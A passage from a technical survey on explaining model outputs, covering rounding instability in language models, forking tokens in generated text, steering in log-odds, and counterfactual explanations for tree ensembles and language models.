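A language model's output can also be flat because computers store numbers with limited precision, which is unrelated to what the model has learned. Near 0.01, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.01 gives 0.01 again. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) studies how such rounding affects Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

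The researchers moved a prompt's embeddings in tiny steps and recorded the final activation. The median change from one step to the next was exactly 0, but the average rate of change was between 260,000 and 8.8 million, because a few steps caused jumps and dividing each jump by a tiny step size gives a large number. The jumps were small, and the final activation never moved by more than 0.015. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between the top two logits stayed the same to four decimal places.

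Islam and colleagues distinguish three ranges of input change. Below about 10⁻¹⁰ in Llama, rounding removes the change and the output stays constant. In the next range, which they call chaotic, the change survives, but the layers amplify rounding errors along with it, so the size of the effect depends little on the direction of the change. At much larger changes, such as 0.1, the real effect outweighs the rounding errors, and some directions matter more than others, as the derivatives predict.

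Rounding can change the chosen token when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a case from the prompt "The capital of France is" and varied the embedding in two directions, by up to 10⁻⁸ each way in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. About 16% of neighboring grid points produced different tokens, and the grid contained 779 to 866 separate regions, depending on the directions. A straight boundary across a grid of this size would separate about 0.25% of neighboring points and leave two regions.

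They suggest that such instability explains why systems of several cooperating language models fail on 23% to 31% of tasks, but they did not test any such system. The logit gaps barely moved on their ordinary prompts, so rounding seems unlikely to change many choices unless the options are nearly tied.

Stable regions come from a model's trained weights and would exist even with exact arithmetic. Their boundaries can be tens of degrees of rotation away. Rounding plateaus are many orders of magnitude smaller, and their size depends on the number format, with larger plateaus in 16-bit than in 64-bit. At this scale the computed output is piecewise constant, like a decision tree's, even though the function it approximates is smooth.

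Rounding plateaus can distort a slope estimated by running the model at two very close inputs. In one direction where the true slope was 615, Islam and colleagues got an estimate of over 900 from a single comparison. Averaging 100 runs with a little random noise brought it close to 600. Software normally computes a network's gradient from the derivative formulas of its layers, so a rounding plateau does not make that gradient 0.

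Rounding may also affect experiments with larger changes. When Hu and colleagues integrated the gradient along the whole patch at layer 54, an average error of 0.13 remained, and doubling the number of steps hardly changed the result. They used a 16-bit format in which neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding could account for much of the error.

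## Sudden changes in what a language model says

A language model's next-token probabilities normally change continuously with its activations, but its text cannot, because each step has to end in one particular token. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest probability. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.00 and 1.99. The software picks the first, but if the second logit rises to 2.01, it picks the second. If no other token has a real chance, the second token's probability has only gone from 49.75% to 50.25%. The chosen token is piecewise constant in the logits, like the output of a decision tree, and it jumps wherever the top two tie. (Close to a tie, a rounding error is enough to switch them.)

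A single response can still change suddenly when tokens are sampled at random. The software gives each token a part of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then draws a number and picks the token whose part contains it. If the first token's part ends at 0.59 and the number is 0.60, the software picks the second token. If the first token's probability rises to 0.61, the same number gives the first token. How often each token appears changes smoothly only over many draws, but a local explanation usually concerns the one response a user received.

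Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a switch in one token can change the final answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a school math problem. Aku invites four friends to his birthday, and the children share 75 cookies equally. Llama-3.2-3B began with "There are 4 friends", continued with a comma, left Aku out of the count and arrived at 18 cookies each. The researchers then took the part of the model's final activation that favors common tokens and shrank it to 65% of its usual size. The next token was then "invited" instead of the comma, and the response went on to count five children and arrive at 15 cookies each.

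The researchers shrank this part at every token, so their changes at later tokens may also have contributed to the new answer. Letting the unmodified model continue from "invited" would show whether they did. Liu and colleagues describe their cases only as illustrations. Over 1,536 problems, the same change corrected 66 wrong answers and made 39 right answers wrong.

Changes to the prompt can have similar effects. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers blocked a small model's access to one word of a math problem, chosen because it seemed to contribute nothing. The final answer changed in 23.0% of these cases. In more than half of them, the new response first differed from the old one at an ordinary word rather than a number or a logical term.

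### Resampling at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for forking tokens, at which a different choice would lead to a very different outcome. They first generated one response greedily. At each position t, they took up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% and ran 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The outcome distribution at position t is then

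oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ,w, summed over the possible tokens w

where p(w) is the probability of token w and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after it. To find sudden changes, they measured how far each oₜ was from the distribution at the start, and fitted this distance with straight segments that could break at any position. They counted a response as having a change point if the data favored at least one break with high confidence.

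One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before token 34 of GPT-3.5's response, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Token 34 was "Mia", and from there almost all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. By the end of the response, the model's probability for Mia Sara was close to 100%. An attribution method would probably attribute the final answer mostly to the earlier mention of her name. That would be accurate for the last step, but it would not identify token 34, where the model could still have answered correctly.

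The formula for oₜ limits how much a single token can change the outcome distribution. The distribution before a token is an average that includes the distribution after it, weighted by the token's probability p, so the token can shift at most a share 1 − p of the outcomes. In one response to a physics question, the model wrote "9.8" where its own equation gave 8.9. The digit 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%, so choosing 9 could shift at most 46% of the outcomes. Bigelow and colleagues report that many of their clearest forking tokens had high probabilities. If any of those were close to 100%, the change must have come from noise or from a neighboring token.

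They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, most of them with 30 questions:

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice math | 30% |
| GSM8K | School math with open answers | 27% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% |
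| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% |

With 30 questions, the 27% for GSM8K is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The high figure for LastLetter is partly expected, because many of those changes happen where the response spells out the answer, and the outcome has to become certain there. The GSM8K cases are more surprising. In one response to a question whose correct answer was 21, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by".

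The paper also estimates the probability that a sampled response never departs from the greedy one at a token that leads to very different outcomes. The average on each task is between 0.13 and 0.33, which suggests that forks are almost everywhere. But the 0.20 average for coin flips is hard to accept. The outcome distribution at the start averages over all these departures, so it should differ clearly from the one at the end, yet most distributions in this task hardly changed. The paper's formula may have added noise. It weights each continuation by its probability, although likely continuations already appear more often in the sample, so a few of the 30 continuations could dominate the result.

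### Larger samples and reasoning models

With 30 continuations, an estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. This is large enough to make a steady curve look jumpy. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, therefore repeated the analysis with 200 continuations for each possible token, using 100 MMLU questions. They used Llama-3-8B and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. For the reasoning model, they resampled at every sentence instead of every token. (An AI agent carried out the research under human direction.)

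Most of the small fluctuations disappeared, shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of the number of continuations, as sampling noise would. The remaining curves were flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp changes. The paper's tests on larger forks cover 35 questions with a shift of more than 15 percentage points between neighboring positions, and 21 with a shift of more than 20. Forks are therefore real, but the 2024 results probably overstate how erratic the text between them is.

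To save computing time, the researchers also tried to recover the curves from fewer continuations by averaging neighboring positions. This worked between forks but blurred the forks themselves, the same drawback that smoothing a jump has in the loan model. In one response from the reasoning model, plain averaging misplaced 27% of the outcomes, while averaging only between detected forks misplaced 0.9%.

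Most token choices matter much less than "Mia" did. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B where it was unusually uncertain, on math problems it solved about half the time. They tried every next token with a probability of at least 1% and ran 128 continuations from each. The best and worst tokens differed in success rate by 7.3 percentage points on average, and a tenth of the problems had gaps of about 14 points or more.

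Even that average is probably too high. If five tokens all had a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the best and worst estimates. But Yang and colleagues could partly predict from the model's activations which tokens would do better, so some of the differences are real.

Other results suggest that the important choices are few and often look trivial. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) finds that reasoning models and the base models they were built from disagree mainly at a few early tokens where the base model is uncertain. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) presents a method that chooses where to branch on competition math problems. It most often picks short symbols such as "=" and "−", and on one set of problems, 83% of the branching points came during or just after a key step.

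### Log-odds, examples and steering

Some sudden changes look gradual when measured in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about −6 at 0.25%. For a choice between two tokens, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used this scale to study how examples in a prompt change a model's behavior. In one of their tasks, a model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt use these labels with swapped meanings. With few examples the model keeps the usual meanings, and with enough examples it switches to the new ones. Steering toward the swapped labels brings the switch forward. The proposed formula is

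log-odds of the swapped label = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and b is the starting value. The researchers fit b, a, γ and α to the data. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which independent pieces of evidence add on the log-odds scale. The formula treats each example as evidence for the new meanings and steering as a change in the starting odds. The exponent makes later examples count for less than earlier ones.

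Suppose b = −6, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log-odds. One unit of steering then always adds 1 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on how many examples the prompt already contains:

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with one unit of steering | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.4 |
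| 16 | −2 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

The steering vector has the same effect on the log-odds with no examples as it does with 36. But someone measuring the probability might conclude that it does almost nothing if they test it without examples, and would find it powerful if they test it with 36. As in the loan example, the slope of the probability is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. With no examples, extrapolating from the slope gives an increase of 1.5 percentage points for six units of steering, but the actual increase is almost 50.

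The formula also gives the point at which the new meanings become more likely than the old ones. With these numbers, that point is 36 examples without steering, 25 with one unit of steering and 16 with two. Under greedy decoding, with only these two options, the label would change abruptly there, even though the log-odds change gradually.

On the labelling task, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B's actual probabilities. The average correlation was 0.98 on five other tasks, in which the model answered yes-or-no questions about its personality and outlook, and Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results on those five. These correlations are high, but many of the strengths left out were only 0.1 away from ones used in the fit, so the test mostly measures how well the formula interpolates between nearby strengths. Predicting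 the number of examples at which the switch happens is harder, and the correlation was still 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

The straight line also has limits. Very strong steering pushed the probability toward 50%, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Thresholds that remain in log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, but a local explanation concerns a single prompt. The average could follow exactly the same smooth curve even if the model switched abruptly from the old meanings to the new ones on every prompt, as long as the switching points were spread out in the right way. So the good fit doesn't show that the log-odds for a single prompt change in a straight line.

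Switching to log-odds may not remove sudden changes, because it removes only the steepness of the model's last step, as in the loan example. Janiak and colleagues found that logit differences also changed sharply at the boundaries of stable regions.

A forking token creates another threshold. Suppose a response has reached a point where token A leads to a certain final answer 98% of the time and token B leads to it 2% of the time. Let z be the log-odds of choosing A over B. If the software samples this token, then

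P(answer) = 0.98p + 0.02(1 − p), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the software picks the token greedily and samples the rest, the probability is 0.02 for negative z and 0.98 for positive z.

| Log-odds of token A | Log-odds of the answer, token sampled | Log-odds of the answer, token picked greedily |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −3.78 | −3.89 |
| −5 | −3.61 | −3.89 |
| −1 | −0.95 | −3.89 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.89 |
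| 6 | 3.78 | 3.89 |

With sampling, raising z from −6 to −5 adds only 0.17 to the log-odds of the answer, while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 1.9. The answer's log-odds level off at both ends because each token occasionally leads to the outcome that usually follows the other token. With greedy decoding, the answer's log-odds jump by 7.8 at z = 0. So the answer's log-odds are not linear in z, even though the token's are.

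Once the token is in the text, z no longer matters. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether steering can still change the answer after that. They asked Llama-3.2-3B for the percentage profit or loss on a book sold at 25.75, given that selling it at 27.50 makes a 10% profit. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and ended with a 3% loss. Steering toward the correct answer worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never after it.

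The steering vector may still have been working, because a constant effect on the log-odds could produce this result. If the word "loss" lowers the log-odds of the correct answer from 0 to −8, a vector that adds 3 raises the probability from 50% to 95% before the word, but only from 0.03% to 0.7% after it. Zur and colleagues ran ten steered continuations at each position, too few to detect such a small gain. They found that steering tended to work better where the unsteered model was more likely to give the desired answer, with a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. A constant effect on the log-odds would also produce that pattern if the probabilities are small. Their steering experiments covered only four questions.

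### Which output to explain

For a long response, one can explain the next token, the answer the model would give if it had to stop now, or the answer it will give after it finishes, and these explanations can differ. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the last two for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 20 responses to difficult math problems. They first interrupted each response after every sentence and made the model answer immediately, 100 times. Calculations changed these forced answers the most. They then let the model continue from each point to a final answer, and compared continuations that kept a sentence with ones that replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the largest effect on the final answer.

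One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first pursued an answer of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of eventually reaching the correct answer rose sharply. Answers forced at that point were still wrong because the conversion had not yet produced a result, so forcing answers missed the turning point.

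*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that single steps seldom matter, since the model could nearly always still reach the correct answer after one step of a finished chain of thought was deleted or altered. But the experiment kept the later steps, which often repeat or use the result of the missing one. Bogdan and colleagues instead generated the later steps again, so a change of plan could affect everything after it. A step can therefore have redirected a response even if deleting it afterwards makes no difference.

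Resampling has a related difficulty because the model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) deals with this by removing a sentence's content repeatedly and counting the removals needed before the content stops reappearing. *Thought Branches* also argues that a single chain of thought is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, because the model could have produced many others from the same prompt.

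In the Mia Sara case, a useful explanation would have two parts. The first would explain the difference between the logits of "Mia" and "Robin" at token 34. This difference doesn't jump at a tie, so attribution methods can at least be applied to it, although steep changes inside the model may still make a gradient misleading. The second would report how often each name leads to each final answer, which requires running the model. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to search a whole response for forks, but once the fork is known, 100 continuations from each name would estimate these frequencies with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

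## Counterfactual explanations as an alternative

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with an income of 50 thousand, you would have got the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people. They argued that an applicant can use the explanation to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without learning how the model works.

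For an input x and a desired output y′, the ideal explanation is the solution to

minimize d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ with f(x′) = y′

where d is a measure of distance. This definition contains only outputs and distances, so it applies to a model with jumps as well as to a smooth one. For the applicant who earns 48 thousand, the answer is 50 thousand. A lender who knows only that the model refuses 48 and approves 60 can find the cutoff by running the model at 54, then 51, then 49.5, halving the range each time. Ten runs locate it to within 0.012 thousand, although the gradient is 0 at every income tested.

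The search itself may still use derivatives. Wachter and colleagues minimized

λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

and raised λ until the output was close enough to y′. They used ADAM, an optimizer that follows gradients, which worked on their small neural networks. On the step model, the first term has a gradient of 0, so only the distance term moves x′, and the search drifts back to 48 from any starting point.

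Repeatedly halving the search range finds a change that crosses the jump, but it can miss a smaller one. In Cheon and colleagues' example, an applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Halving the range between 99% and 0% leads to the cutoff at 50.4% and misses the smaller change to 67.7%.

### Exact search in tree ensembles

Each cell of a tree ensemble is a box, and the point in a box nearest to an input is easy to find. Each feature keeps its value if it is already within the box's range, and otherwise moves to the nearest edge. In the two-split tree, the output is 10 only when x₁ is above 3 and x₂ is above 2, so reaching it from (1, 1.5) requires raising x₁ by just over 2 and x₂ by just over 0.5.

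With one tree, a program can do this for every leaf and keep the nearest result. T trees with L leaves each can produce up to Lᵀ cells. Many of these combinations are impossible, but *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) found more than a million real cells with only a handful of trees.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) searches for the nearest counterfactual without listing the cells. It describes each numerical feature by the interval between thresholds that contains it. This loses no information because the model treats all values in an interval alike. A constraint solver then chooses one interval per feature and one leaf per tree so that the choices are consistent and produce the desired class, ruling out large groups of cells at once. For random forests of 100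 trees, each up to five splits deep, the median time was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds on ten datasets. In almost every case, the solver also proved that no nearer counterfactual exists. This proof matters because, as Günther and colleagues showed, a counterfactual can be uninformative unless it is guaranteed to be the nearest.

Other methods answer faster by preparing the forest in advance or giving up some accuracy. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) converts the forest into a list of boxes once and indexes them, after which exact answers take a fraction of a second. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada search only cells that contain a real record. The changes they find are larger than necessary but more likely to be realistic.

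### How hard exact explanations can be

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, worked out how hard several kinds of explanation are to compute in the worst case:

| Task | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest features whose change can alter the decision | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check whether fixing a given set of features guarantees the decision | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
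| Find the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Compute Shapley values | Polynomial time | #P-hard |

Polynomial time means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. No algorithm can solve every case of the NP-complete and coNP-complete tasks in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Researchers believe the Σ₂ᴾ-complete and #P-hard tasks are harder still. The first row is based on the number of changed features, regardless of how far each one moves, but finding the nearest counterfactual by distance is also NP-hard for forests.

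The last row is consistent with TreeSHAP's speed. TreeSHAP explains the sum of the leaf values, so it can handle each tree separately, whereas Bassan and colleagues consider the final decision after the trees vote.

Limiting the number of trees removes the difficulty, but making them smaller does not. The computation grows roughly as the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. Three trees with eight leaves each have at most 512 combinations, while 100 such trees have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This seems too cautious for counterfactuals, since the constraint solver handled 100 trees in seconds. The proofs show that some ensembles will be too hard for any such solver, but they don't show that ordinary ensembles will be.

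### Comparing leaf values

A lender can also explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with someone the model accepted. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, does this for boosted ensembles. Because the score is a sum of leaf values, the gap between two people's scores is the sum of the differences in the trees where they reach different leaves. Here is an example with three trees:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score |
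|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Accepted applicant | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The second tree accounts for the whole gap of 0.9. This attribution is exact and involves no derivatives or sampling. The accepted applicant serves as a baseline, so a different one would give a different explanation.

Applicants cannot act on a tree, so Luzio attributes each tree's difference to the feature at the split where the two paths first separate. In one example from a home-equity credit dataset, the rejected applicant scored 0.151 and the accepted one scored 0.733, with a cutoff of 0.5. Of the 2.734 gap in log-odds, Luzio's method attributed 2.260 to the rejected applicant's revolving balance, which was 81% of their credit limit, compared with 0% for the accepted applicant. But paying off the balance alone adds only 1.110 to the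 log-odds, which raises the score to about 0.35, still below the cutoff. The attributed amount is larger because, below the split on revolving balance, the paths also depend on other features that differ between the two applicants.

How the credit is divided between features also depends on the order in which the tree tests them. In the two-split tree, the paths of (0, 0) and (5, 3.4) separate at the first split, so whichever feature the tree tests first gets the full credit of 10. Two trees that compute the same function can therefore give opposite explanations, as with path-dependent TreeSHAP. Luzio confirmed that the credits added up to the gap for 2,060 applicants and other cases, with errors no larger than 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Like completeness, this check only covers the total, not how the credit is divided between features.

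The method finds an accepted training record that shares many leaves with the applicant and has similar feature values. It then recommends that the applicant copy that record's values on the credited features. Luzio found that copying from an arbitrary accepted record changed the decision about as often. Choosing a similar record mainly makes the recommendation shorter and more realistic. Even so, the method changed 58% of the features on the home-equity data, compared with 14% for NICE, a rival method.

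### Anchors for flat behavior

Where the output is flat, people may want to know how far the flat region extends. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, answer this with a rule, called an anchor, that is enough to keep the output the same in nearly all cases. Two quantities describe a rule A:

precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage = P(z satisfies A)

Here z is a randomly altered input. The search is for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, running the model on altered inputs to estimate which condition gives the highest precision.

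For "This movie is not bad", the anchor was the presence of "not" and "bad", which nearly guaranteed a positive prediction. For a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts whether loans will go bad, a credit score of at most 649 was enough for a prediction of "bad". The anchor for one prediction of "good" had two conditions, a score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000.

For the applicant with 48 thousand, the natural anchor is "income below 50", which has a precision of 1. But if the altered incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, "income below 52.6" still has a precision of 0.95 and covers more, so the definition prefers it. The applicant would then wrongly conclude that the model refuses 52 thousand. The exceptions that the definition allows can all lie just past the cutoff, where they matter most. (According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard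 software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage.)

For tree ensembles, exact methods can rule out exceptions to an explanation. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza et al. look for a range for each feature such that the prediction cannot change while every feature stays in its range. Many sets of ranges can qualify, so they choose the one that covers the most input space.

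Anchors and counterfactuals complement each other. In the two-split tree, the input (2, 1) has an output of 0. Either "x₁ is at most 3" or "x₂ is at most 2" is enough to guarantee that output, so each is an anchor. The counterfactual has to change both features, but someone who saw only one anchor might think that changing that feature would be enough to change the output.

### Editing text

For text, a counterfactual is an edited version of the prompt. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways to produce one. A program replaces keywords one at a time, changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review, for example, or a separate language model writes candidate edits. The program then runs the model being explained on each candidate and keeps a small edit that changes the output. Every candidate is real text, so the result doesn't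 depend on how the model behaves between token embeddings.

A search for counterfactuals can test only a tiny share of the possible edits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, replacing one token in a 20-token prompt gives 2.56 million candidates, and replacing two gives about 3 trillion. A successful edit proves that the edit is enough to change the output, but not that it is the smallest one that would. If the model samples its answers, each candidate also needs several runs.

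### Asking a language model about its own decisions

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take much less work. Mayne and colleagues tested this approach with seven models from 2024 and 2025. They used three tasks with two to four features each: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could describe every one in words, record the model's decision, and find the true nearest counterfactual.

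They then asked each model for an input that would have changed its decision, and tested that input in a new conversation. An answer was valid if the decision did change. Its excess distance was how much further it went than the nearest counterfactual, on a scale where 1 is the span of the dataset. In separate runs, they asked for the smallest change that would work. These are the results for OpenAI's o3:

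| Measure | Request | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess distance of valid answers | Any change | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Average excess distance of valid answers | Smallest change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Answers that were exactly the nearest | Any change | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers that were exactly the nearest | Smallest change | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

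When asked for any change, o3 always gave a valid counterfactual, but often only by making extreme changes. To make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When it was asked for the smallest change, only around 40% of its counterfactuals were valid. Across all seven models, average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the exact nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

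A model with no information about its own boundary would show the same trade-off. Suppose the distance to the boundary varies evenly between 0 and 0.5. Always moving by 0.5 gives 100% validity and an average excess of 0.25, while always moving by 0.1 gives 20% validity and an average excess of 0.05. The low excess distances in the second request are therefore weak evidence that the model has information about its boundary, because they are measured only on answers that reached it.

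Mayne and colleagues also tested other explanations for the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's boundary moved slightly when they reworded the question, but 91.4% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. Some models had trouble comparing distances, but o3 picked the nearest of four options every time. They also read 30 chains of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and none contained an attempt to predict the model's own decision. Telling the model to make that prediction raised the share of valid answers only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

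Newer models may do better, but users don't have to rely on a model's predictions of its own behavior. A program can request many candidate counterfactuals, run each one in a new conversation and keep the one closest to the original input that changes the output.

### The choice of distance

The nearest counterfactual depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), their admission test score (LSAT) and their race. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. For two students, three distance measures gave these answers:

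| Actual GPA and LSAT | Squared changes, original units | Squared changes, scaled | Absolute changes, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 and 48.0 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.5 and 33.1 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.9 and 34.1 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

In the original units, a one-point change in GPA counts the same as a one-point change in the test score, so the search changes GPA to impossible values. Scaling divides each change by how much the feature varies in the data. Wachter and colleagues recommend using absolute changes with scaling because this tends to leave most features unchanged.

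This dependence on the choice of distance is a weakness, but attributions depend on a baseline in much the same way. A distance can at least represent how hard each change is for the applicant. However, the lender seldom knows how hard the changes are, and the difficulty may differ between two people with identical records.

Several counterfactuals can also be equally close to the original input. Suppose a model approves anyone with an income of at least 50 thousand or debts of at most 10 thousand. An applicant with an income of 48 thousand and debts of 12 thousand would be approved after either raising the income by 2 thousand or reducing the debts by 2 thousand. An explanation that reports only one of these changes hides the other. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that the model depended on it. The counterfactuals for white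 students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students.

### Unrealistic and impossible changes

The nearest input with a different output may not resemble any real case. Khouna and colleagues checked their exact counterfactuals with an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector. The share that passed ranged from 18% on a dataset of wheat seeds to 96% on census data. Parmentier and Vidal had already shown in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) how to build this detector into the search as a constraint. With the constraint, every counterfactual is guaranteed to pass, but the median time in the 2026 experiments rose to between 9 and 43 seconds.

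Even a realistic input may be unattainable for a particular person. The recommendation in Luzio's example also included raising the average age of the applicant's accounts from 38 to 74 months. When Luzio removed impossible changes from the recommendations of four methods, the share of recommendations that changed the decision, averaged over three datasets, fell from 93–99% to 40–45%.

Luzio concludes that recommendations with many changes hold up better under this filter than those with few. The evidence is weak, because Luzio's method reached 44.7% under the filter, while the other three reached 39.7% to 43.2%. Its score rose to 57.2% when it considered feasibility while choosing the accepted record, but Luzio did not adapt the other methods to do the same. An exact solver can fix age and restrict other features to moving in one direction from the start. Its answers then always change the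 decision, and if no feasible change exists, it can prove that.

Changing one feature can also change another. A counterfactual normally holds all other features constant, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time with their current employer. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because accurate causal models are hard to build, but a search can consider linked features together.

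### Answers that switch between similar people

In the income-or-debt example, someone with an income of 48 and debts of 12.1 is advised to earn more, but with debts of 11.9 they are advised to reduce their debts. The model refuses them in both cases, so the advice changes even though the output stays the same. *Counterfactual Maps* shows that the same thing happens in any tree ensemble with several accepted boxes. The map divides the inputs into areas according to which box is nearest, and the advice can switch at the borders. Fokkema and colleagues proved that useful advice cannot always change continuously, so better algorithms cannot remove this problem. Approximate searches can also give the same person different answers from different starting points.

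The size of the required change, however, never jumps. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with the desired output. Then

|D(x₁) − D(x₂)| ≤ d(x₁, x₂)

because someone at x₁ can first move to x₂ and then make the change that works from there. An applicant with 49.8 thousand is 0.2 from approval and one with 49.9 is 0.1 from it, however steep the model is at 50.

Giving several different counterfactuals also makes the switch less abrupt:

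| Debts | Nearest counterfactual | Both counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | Earn 2 more | Earn 2 more, or owe 2.1 less |
| 11.9 | Owe 1.9 less | Earn 2 more, or owe 1.9 less |

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, which also helps people who cannot make the nearest change. They find different counterfactuals by starting the search from different points, while software such as DiCE searches for diverse ones directly. A real ensemble can have far too many counterfactuals to list, so someone has to choose which ones the applicant sees. If a lender shows only the three nearest, a small change in the applicant's record can still replace the third with a different one.

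## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction as an alternative

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how a model computes its output by making finite changes inside the model, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes only the input. A researcher proposes a small algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network, and copies the activation of one of those parts from a run on one input into a run on another. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap.

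Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tried this on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d. The correct output is yes if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and no otherwise. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

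P = (a = b), Q = (c = d), output = yes if P = Q

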